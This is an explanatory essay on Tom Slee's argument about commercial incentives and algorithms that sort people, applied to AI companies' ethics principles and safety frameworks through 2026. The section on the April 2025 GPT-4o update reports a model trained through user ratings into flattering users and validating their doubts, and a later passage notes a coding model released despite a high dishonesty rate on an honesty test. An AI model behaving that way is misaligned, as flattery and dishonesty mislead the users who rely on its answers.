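# Tom Slee on Commercial Incentives and AI Companies' Ethics Commitments

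## Slee's chapter and the company promises it responded to

"The Incompatible Incentives of Private-Sector AI" is a chapter by the technology writer Tom Slee in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). It is about algorithms that sort people, such as software that filters job applicants or picks the next video on YouTube. Slee argues that people change their behaviour to suit these algorithms, that the algorithms then need rules to keep them working, and that the companies that own the algorithms are badly placed to write those rules. When he wrote, the large technology companies had only recently published their first AI ethics principles. From 2023 the laboratories that build the most capable AI models made further promises, this time about the dangers of AI. Slee's argument offers one way to judge how far commercial firms will keep either kind of promise.

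Slee came to the subject from the software industry. According to OR Books, one of his publishers, he has a PhD in theoretical chemistry, has had a long career in software and lives in Waterloo, Canada. A March 2019 draft of *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI* lists his affiliation as SAP SE, the German business-software company, and includes a footnote in which he distinguishes his opinions from his employer's. He does not criticise SAP among the companies he discusses.

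He had written two books by then. Between the Lines published the first, *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart: The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, in June 2006. In it he criticized what he calls MarketThink. Slee (2005) defined this in *Voting With Their Feet?*, a blog post advertising the book, as the belief that the free market gives people what they want so long as they can make individual choices. He argued against it using game theory, the study of situations in which each person's best move depends on what everyone else does. Behrens, in a review of the book, found the writing uneven and complained that Slee kept mentioning collective action as the alternative without developing it.

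The second book, *What's Yours Is Mine: Against the Sharing Economy* (2015, revised edition December 2017), argues that the friendly talk of sharing and community from companies such as Uber and Airbnb covers a harsh free-market business. A review that OR Books reposted quotes Slee as saying he wrote it because the sharing economy "appeals to ideals with which I and many others identify" and uses them "to build massive private fortunes". The handbook chapter takes its game theory from the first book and its attention to companies whose language doesn't match their business from the second.

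Slee developed the chapter during 2019. In March he published an essay, *Private Sector AI: Ethics and Incentives* (2019), in the Toronto journal *C4eJ*, and he dated the full draft of the chapter 31 March. On 20 August he posted a version on his website, *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (2019), which is the one quoted below. Oxford University Press published the handbook, edited by Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das, in July 2020, according to the cover sheet of Kuipers's *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020), another of its 44 chapters. Slee finished about three years before ChatGPT was released, and the deep-learning products he had in mind were Google search, Facebook's News Feed, Siri, Alexa, Uber's pricing and Airbnb's search.

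### What the companies had promised

Slee spends one paragraph on the promises. He writes that the platform companies had recognised that they needed a reputation as responsible stewards of AI to "avoid a costly backlash". They issued public commitments to ethical AI, set up ethics boards and industry organisations, and joined the European Commission's expert group on the subject. He cites Google's and Microsoft's principles in a footnote but does not quote them, although their wording bears on his argument.

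The oldest of these efforts is the Partnership on AI, founded by Amazon, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, described it as a non-profit that would host open discussion and formulate best practices. Members "endeavor to uphold" the eight statements in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, most of which commit them to seeking, striving, listening or engaging. One comes close to a prohibition, committing members to work to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. None of the eight includes a test that a member could fail or a consequence for failing it.

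Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) is a book-length statement built around six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. To put them into practice, the company had created an internal committee called AETHER (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research), which it dates to 2017. Senior leaders from Microsoft's engineering, research, consulting and legal organisations sat on the committee, which is presumably the sort of thing Slee means by an ethics board.

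In the foreword, the Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum call the view that AI needs only ethical principles and best practices "unrealistic and even misguided". They write that AI will require "a new generation of laws", but they want governments to legislate only after the technology has matured, society has agreed on principles, and practitioners have worked out best practices, in that order. They expect this sequence to take more than a couple of years and less than two decades. Microsoft and Slee therefore agreed that promises would not be enough. But Microsoft proposed that companies govern themselves in the meantime under existing privacy and liability law, and Slee attacks this kind of self-government.

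Google published its principles in June 2018, after a revolt by its own staff. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees had signed a petition that April against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and that dozens resigned the following month. (Slee credits scandals, critics and academics with forcing the companies' hands. He could have added employees.) Google announced seven objectives, among them social benefit, the avoidance of unfair bias, safety testing and accountability to people. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

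- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google, which has since removed this list, called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The ban on "overall harm" was less concrete than the weapons clause, because it let Google go ahead despite a material risk of harm if Google itself believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But even under the weapons clause, it is not obvious whether software for analysing drone footage, which the staff had protested about, counts as directly facilitating injury. In the same post Google committed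 to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, and expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

### The presentation gap

Companies that make statements like these can develop what Slee calls a presentation gap, a difference between the values a company presents through its brand and what its systems do. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) as a set of performances that people adapt to the setting. People accept that someone behaves differently at work and at home, but they expect some coherence and call a person two-faced if the performances differ too much.

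Slee argues that companies with brands also perform, and that it pays them to show "a generous and humane face" in public and a harsher one when managing the bottom line. The ethical demand for coherence still applies to them. His example is Nike at the end of the 1990s, which sold its shoes with the empowering slogan "Just Do It" while the workers who made them endured sweatshop conditions. He thought technology companies were in the same position by 2019, with value-driven brands but algorithms that were "too often biased, opaque, and unfair".

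This argument does not require anyone to be lying. Goffman's performers need not have a single "real" self behind the performances, and on Slee's account the sincerity of Google's executives matters little compared with whether the company's conduct matches its principles, which outsiders can in theory check. Slee similarly identifies independent fair-trade and sustainability certification as the legacy of the fight over Nike, because it gives a company a chance to demonstrate its values. He does not discuss how well the labels worked.

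### Bias, and the problem after bias

Slee thinks engineers may be able to close part of the gap. Microsoft gives the example of a facial-recognition system that may misread children's expressions if developers train it only on adult faces. Developers can measure this kind of bias by counting the errors for each group, then add the missing faces and count again. Companies were already paying for a good deal of such work. Slee's examples are statistical criteria for fairness, ways of explaining a model's results, and unbiased data sets for key problems.

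He also sees why large companies like the approach. They are good at meeting technical criteria, and a published standard gives them a benchmark to point to when someone accuses them later. Auditable criteria also fit into product development and release. A standard that takes expertise and investment to meet keeps smaller firms out, as risk-management regulation does in finance and healthcare. Companies can therefore make money by doing the right thing on bias. Slee does not spell out the implication, but if companies keep the promises that make them money, a good record on bias is weak evidence that they will keep the promises that cost them money.

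Slee does not think anyone has solved bias. Outside auditors still find faults that internal teams miss, and he cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. He also becomes less optimistic as the chapter goes on. Near the start, he writes that auditable algorithms and data sets "do promise mechanisms for closing the presentation gap", but in the last paragraph he says only that there "may be a faint technical path forward".

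Slee is mainly interested in algorithms that are "too good not to use", whereas critics who complain about bias are in effect saying that an algorithm is not good enough. Suppose a hiring score is accurate and perfectly unbiased, and employers adopt it because it is accurate. Much now depends on the score, so applicants work on their scores, and the data that made the system accurate stops describing the people who apply. A better model would not solve this, since the score became so important because the model was good.

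Slee writes that this second gap "cannot be translated into research projects to be solved by computer scientists". That seems too strong, because Moritz Hardt and colleagues had already named such a project in 2016. They called it strategic classification, which means designing classifiers for use on people who will try to game them. A weaker version of Slee's claim still holds, because somebody has to decide which responses count as gaming and which are fair play, and computer science can't settle that.

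### The thesis

Slee opens his abstract with the thesis in its shortest form: "Algorithms that sort people into categories are plagued by incompatible incentives." The incentives belong in the first place to the people whom the algorithm sorts, his "subjects" (an organisation can be one too). Subjects want a good result and adjust themselves to get it, and their adjustments may make the algorithm less accurate. To keep it accurate the owner has to add guardrails, by which Slee means limits on what subjects may do. (Today the word usually means limits on what an AI model may do.)

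Writing and enforcing guardrails is a kind of government. A company that owns both an algorithm and the rules around it is tempted to present itself through whichever suits the moment and to use the gap between the two to escape regulation, which Slee calls regulatory arbitrage. He concludes that market forces alone will not solve the problem, that technology companies are "ill-suited and ill-positioned" to design or implement the rules, and that someone outside them has to act.

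Slee's argument starts with problems that don't depend on profit. A charity that ran a hiring score would also have applicants gaming it, and would also need guardrails. Profit matters one step later, because it gives an owner a reason to leave the algorithm and the guardrails in conflict. It follows from the chapter that profit makes ethics promises unreliable, but that claim comes late in the argument and leaves out most of what is distinctive about it.

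Slee also does not discuss catastrophic risk. The harms he considers are on the scale of an Uber driver missing a bonus or a child finding something disturbing on YouTube Kids, and he does not address laboratories racing each other to build more powerful models. Applying his argument to the later safety pledges therefore means extending it. The pledges are also a different kind of rule, because companies wrote them for themselves, while Slee's guardrails are rules that a company writes for other people.

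### The later pledges

All of these pledges are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make and no outside body can enforce as such. Some are safety frameworks, in which a laboratory publishes which model capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework usually relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a pause. A laboratory might set one at the point where a model could give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon.

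- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes them as "non-binding". The promises that EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists include security testing before release and the sharing of information about managing risks.
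- 19 September 2023: Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 21 May 2024: the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made public a set of pledges by 16 companies, among them OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. Those without a safety framework would publish one, with thresholds for intolerable risk that the companies would define themselves, taking input from home governments "as appropriate". In the most extreme case, according to the UK government, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

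## How sorting people creates a need for rules

Slee thinks most debate about AI ethics treats an algorithm as a camera and asks whether its picture of the world is fair and accurate. He prefers to think of an algorithm as an engine, following the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called financial models "an engine, not a camera" because they change the markets they are supposed to describe. Algorithms that sort people also change what they describe, because people who care how they are sorted will change their behavior.

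Even a small change in record-keeping can change how many people are counted in a category. In 1927 the Dutch authorities began recording causes of death for statistics separately from those on public death certificates, and the number of deaths in Amsterdam recorded as syphilis or suicide rose considerably. Presumably this was because the real cause could now be recorded without hurting a bereaved family, not because more people were dying of either.

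Slee's main example is the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Employers used the ranking to find good students, so students used it to decide where to apply, and any school that wanted good students had to work on its rank. No school could easily opt out while employers and students kept using the ranking, and it came to dominate many parts of law school life.

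### When it pays to respond

According to Slee, whether a subject invests in a better result depends on three factors. The subject must be able to make the change (presentation cost), the change must affect the algorithm's output (sensitivity), and the output must have serious consequences for the subject (impact). He loosely describes an algorithm as having high elasticity when presentation cost is low and sensitivity and impact are high. Such an algorithm is likely to be fragile, because its owner trained it on people who were not yet trying to influence its output.

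Slee gives no formula, but his factors fit a standard one from economics. A subject responds when

V × Δp > c

where V is what the good outcome is worth (impact), Δp is how much the change raises the chance of getting it (sensitivity), and c is what the change costs. Suppose a job is worth 10,000 to an applicant, and a hiring filter gives people with a degree a 0.2 better chance of getting it. The degree is then worth 2,000. If it costs strong applicants 1,000 and weak applicants 3,000, only the strong ones get it, and the filter works. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. Slee calls such a system incentive-compatible, since it still works when everyone in it follows their own interest.

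If the degree costs everyone 1,000, all the applicants get it, and none of them has to lie or break a rule. If half the applicants are strong, then half of those who pass the filter are strong, which is no better than picking at random. This is a pooling equilibrium. Slee connects it with Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

The formula also shows why, as Slee warns, the trouble can stay hidden until an algorithm is in wide use. The filter that worked, with costs of 1,000 and 3,000, separates people only if the job is worth between 5,000 and 15,000. Below that range nobody gets a degree for the job's sake, and above it the weak applicants get one too. A company that tests the filter where little is at stake will therefore not find the upper limit. Wide use can also lower c, because it creates a market for people who help with the optimizing,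 such as search-engine consultants and tax accountants.

Slee suspects that deep learning is especially elastic. He points to adversarial examples, where changes to an image too small for a person to see make a model misclassify it. In his example, a model labels a macaw as a bookcase. I think this is the weakest part of his case for elasticity, because a researcher who can compute the right change to a picture can fool a model much more easily than someone filling in a job application.

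His other point, that generative tools make it cheap to produce convincing material, has held up better.

Job applications are a good test of this. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short contracts and write a proposal for each. Before large language models were common, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort and was a sign of an able worker. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Once the models had spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before the models spread, and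 the least able fifth 14% more often.

That is very close to separation turning into pooling. The simulated employers could still judge workers by visible characteristics such as their reputation on the site, but these were a poor guide to ability. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied real employers on the same site after it introduced a cover-letter writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake and whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the following five months, although they call this result preliminary. So the signal failed much as Slee would expect, and employers switched to another without anybody writing a new rule, which may have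 put newcomers without a reputation at a disadvantage.

### Four kinds of response

Slee classifies responses by two questions: whether the input is valid, and whether it sustains or erodes the intent of the system, meaning what the system is for. (The output is only a proxy for that.)

| | Sustains the intent | Erodes the intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid input** | Strong applicants earn a degree that weak ones find too costly | Everyone earns the degree, and it stops distinguishing them |
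| **Invalid input** | Case workers enter false data to get a sound welfare decision | Customers post joke reviews to sink a restaurant's rating |

The legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that case workers using Ontario Works, a system for deciding who is eligible for welfare, sometimes entered false data to get results that matched their professional judgment. Sometimes they had little choice, because the software required them to fill in a field that did not apply to the client. Botto Bistro, a restaurant in San Francisco, objected to how the review site Yelp treated it and asked to be taken off. When Yelp refused, the restaurant tried to become the lowest-rated place on the site by encouraging its customers to leave over-the-top one-star reviews.

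Slee thinks all four kinds of response can be ethically justified, which makes it hard to write rules about them. A ban on false data would stop Botto Bistro's customers, but it would also stop the case workers, and it would do nothing about the degrees. The categories are also harder to tell apart when the inputs are more complicated than a birth date or a diploma. For example, nobody can say what a true four-star rating is.

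### Guardrails

Slee writes that, "in general", algorithms that classify people are "incentive-incompatible" and so need guardrails. The claim about incentives is too sweeping, since his own separating equilibrium is a case where incentives are enough. He does show that incentives work only under certain conditions, and that an algorithm's success tends to undermine those conditions. He also concedes in a footnote that "guardrail" is the designer's word, and that someone being classified might prefer "straitjacket".

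In the formula, a guardrail raises c for the responses the owner wants to prevent. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) give the example of a lender who can check applicants' claims. An applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate a reported income at 0.3, or misreport assets at 0.2, and being caught lying costs another 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected penalty is 0.1, so lying about assets costs 0.3 in total and is the lowest-cost option. If the lender detects 40%, the expected penalty is 0.8 and both lies cost at least 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The detection rate alone can therefore determine whether people game a system or improve themselves.

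This supports Slee's view that an algorithm and its guardrails are inseparable. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that it matters who sets the rules. An applicant responds only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so rare checks with harsh penalties deter as well as frequent checks with mild ones. But a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harsh penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the frequent checks.

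Guardrails can restrict what people do in everyday life. During a trial of facial recognition in London, police fined a man after he covered his face and objected to their questions. Slee expects the makers of self-driving cars to want rules for pedestrians, who may start stepping into the road once they know the cars will always stop. Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, had already suggested asking people "to be lawful and considerate".

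They also do not scale as the algorithm does. An algorithm can process another million cases at little extra cost, whereas guardrails have to deal with particular contexts and with facts that the model leaves out. Companies tried to automate the moderation of content and repeatedly fell back on people working behind the scenes, which the writer Astra Taylor calls "fauxtomation". (Slee was writing in 2019, and language models can now read context far better than the filters he knew. They can't settle what the rules ought to be.)

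YouTube is his fullest example. Its recommendation system met all three conditions for high elasticity: producers could experiment cheaply, they could quickly see from view counts what worked, and a recommendation could bring an enormous audience. In November 2017 the writer James Bridle described the effect on YouTube Kids. Producers copied whatever was popular and filled their titles with brand names, nursery rhymes and search terms. Bridle counted at least 17 million versions of the "Finger Family" song alone. Some of the videos aimed at children were disturbing.

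After Bridle's essay went viral, YouTube removed channels under its community guidelines. One belonged to Davey Orgill, who had left his job to make superhero parodies and had reached two million viewers. He complained that "for a year their algorithm pushed this content". Another producer, Johnny Tanner, said he could find nobody at YouTube to tell him what he had done wrong. Both men had an obvious interest in blaming the algorithm, and their testimony can't establish how much of the material YouTube's system caused, though it is consistent with the incentives. Bridle wrote that unknown people were "hacking" YouTube, and Slee answers that they were no more hacking it than someone who minimizes a tax bill is hacking the tax system. The kind of checking a lender does would not have helped here either, because there was no false claim to detect. Somebody had to judge which videos were unfit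 for children, and YouTube did this after it had already rewarded them.

### What the mathematics supports

Computer scientists have studied how much an owner can achieve by designing a better algorithm, without guardrails. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the draft of the 2016 paper that gave the field its name, describes a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier, and "Contestant" then changes the input if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants to classify people as they were before any changes.

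Hardt and colleagues open with the example that the number of books in a home predicts a child's success at school. If a school used this for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books and knows that parents will buy up to 50 more. It can set the bar at 150, which only homes that started with at least 100 can reach. Hardt and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can efficiently get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has a price and moving between two states costs the difference.

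So an owner can sometimes keep an algorithm accurate by anticipating the gaming, a possibility Slee does not consider. But the families with 100 books now have to buy 50 useless ones, and the school has to know what gaming costs families. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. They also tested their method with simulated gaming on 7,076 real posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when the gaming was modest and the assumptions about costs were wrong.

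People also don't calculate as the formula assumes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) report user studies in which people showed systematic biases in how they responded to an algorithm, and they show that such biases can either help or harm the firm. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) find that a defence can fail in two ways. If people game less than expected, the owner has raised the threshold unnecessarily and rejects qualified applicants, such as a child whose parents own 100 books and never thought of buying more. If they game more than expected, the owner accepts unqualified applicants.

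Most companies do something simpler and retrain the model on new data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied when repeated retraining settles on one model. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. In their result, ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes a little, and β and γ describe the curvature of the function that scores the model's errors. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, but can fail to converge if it is 1 or above.

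One of their examples shows how retraining can go wrong. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, but the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half, and 1 whenever it is less. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

The quantity ε is the closest counterpart in this work to Slee's elasticity, and the theorem divides his claim into two cases. If people respond weakly, ordinary retraining can be enough to reach a stable model, which is also close to the most accurate one available, but if they respond strongly, the owner may be unable to find a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that the change is abrupt. Just above the threshold of 1, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which an efficient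 algorithm is unlikely to exist. This is a worst-case result, and a particular hiring system might be much easier. All of the theorems also assume that the owner wants accuracy and can define it, which YouTube could not do with a count of views.

### The GPT-4o update

A measure can go wrong in this way even when people do not adapt to it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

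OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

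The test results also supported releasing the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it chose to release the update. OpenAI now says this was "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

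The testers' warning may have been more specific than that. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, and four employees said users of this version were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same investigation, adds that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

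In Slee's cases, people change their behaviour to suit an algorithm. In OpenAI's case, users only pressed a button for the answers they liked, and training changed the model to suit their ratings. The model was in the position of the YouTube producers, with ratings in place of views. Rules for users would therefore not have helped, so OpenAI made rules for itself. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

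## Why a company may bend the rules it writes for itself

YouTube's recommendation system promoted videos that the company's own community guidelines forbade. Slee describes four temptations for a company that owns both the system and the rules and can gain from leaving them in conflict.

### Four temptations

A company can call a built-in conflict of incentives a bug. Uber drivers complained of "phantom requests", which appeared briefly in the app and vanished before they could respond. Some bonuses depended on accepting a high share of requests, so the phantoms could cost drivers money. Uber blamed network problems and promised a fix. Slee argues that this language keeps outsiders away, because fixing bugs is the software company's own business, and that in another industry the same failure would be a breach of contract. The example isn't ideal, because he gives no evidence that Uber's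 explanation was false, and a network fault is not a conflict of incentives. But the drivers bore the cost while they waited for the fix, and Uber gave them no effective way to reach a person who could help.

A company can also leave its values unenforced until its brand is in danger. Airbnb presented itself as a community of regular people who occasionally shared their own homes, but its systems let hosts run several listings, hide behind front organisations or rent a place out 365 nights a year, and Airbnb earned money from all of it. When New York City threatened to restrict its market, the company expelled a thousand hosts, claiming they did not provide the experience its community expected. "Code was overruled by brand", Slee writes. He had investigated the episode with Murray Cox, and he cites a news headline about Airbnb purging 1,500 "unflattering" listings just before it released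 data on the city.

That purge would also count as his third temptation, using control of information to hide failures or confuse the issue. Uber knew far more about its drivers than they knew about Uber, and used this to shape their behaviour. Slee adds that a company can give data only to academics it chooses. Each paper may be independent, but the company has still decided what anyone can study.

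Finally, a company can become so embedded that those who depend on it cannot refuse it. Uber wanted to be part of city transit and to license its data back to the cities where it operated. A city that depends on a platform cannot easily stop using it, and so loses its say over how the platform runs. Slee saw the same approach in the Toronto project of Sidewalk, a Google subsidiary. Sidewalk abandoned the project in May 2020, before Toronto could come to depend on it, so his account of that project is mostly a forecast.

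### Thresholds that a laboratory applies to itself

A capability threshold is also a sorting rule, because it divides models into those that need extra safeguards and those that don't, though Slee did not apply his argument to safety frameworks. The laboratory writes the rule, runs the tests, interprets the results and bears the expense if a model crosses the threshold. The employer in Slee's hiring example wants to know which applicants are good, but a laboratory whose model is close to a threshold has reason to want the tests to show that the model falls below it.

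In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, lists the same incentive among the justifications for the rewrite. Reaching a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

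Such pressure can do the most harm where the tests give no clear answer. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks as a further check. Two weeks later it replaced its policy with one that had no such threshold. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive, but outsiders can do little to rule one out.

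A numerical threshold leaves less room for judgement, but a company can still argue that it doesn't apply. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models do.

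### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. Version 2.0, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act, if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

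Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, dated 14 May 2025, still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves whom the company's next security standard had to stop. Anthropic's reason was that the threats in question did not depend on an employee stealing a model. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic brought it into force that same month.

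Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, changed much more. ASL-3 in the table below is Anthropic's name for its existing safeguards, which include filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | If safeguards fall short, unless rivals lack equivalent ones | Only in certain competitive situations |
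| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automation of AI research | Two thresholds | One, close to the higher of the two |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if a single close rival is careless, which is the case Anthropic worries about most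 and the one in which a promise to pause would hurt it most.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call the risk low, but the results were not enough to prove it was high. Second, policymakers in Washington had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

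Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but partly changed their minds. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a report would not cause the outcry that breaking a promise would. They also point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. They worry that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", and that other companies will weaken their commitments too without adopting the new reporting.

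Their defence is that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They had never thought a real pause likely, so they preferred the company to admit it. This is a reasonable argument about the future, but it doesn't address people who had already acted on the old promise. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many had relied on it "when making important decisions".

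Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report. In May it extended the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which in February had covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, to include comparable damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, requires it to show completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

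Anthropic also kept some of the new promises. It published a full *Risk Report* in August. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that on 6 October it met a goal due in January 2027. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, but it did set the deadline in advance.

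Anthropic then stated, in a 10 November filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the research threshold. Version 3.4 counts this threshold as met if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. In its example, effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold, or two normal years' worth, in a doubled year. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected of future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

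Anthropic declared the threshold reached once doing so no longer committed it to a pause, which is what we would expect if the argument about incentives is right. But its models had also improved a great deal since February, so the declaration may only reflect that improvement.

### Google and OpenAI

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. Google now promises to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for international law. Its old principles applied that kind of weighing only to "overall harm", but it now covers weapons too. The change narrowed the presentation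 gap by weakening Google's promises, whereas Slee wanted companies to close it by behaving better.

OpenAI did not delete any requirements, but its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let it adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

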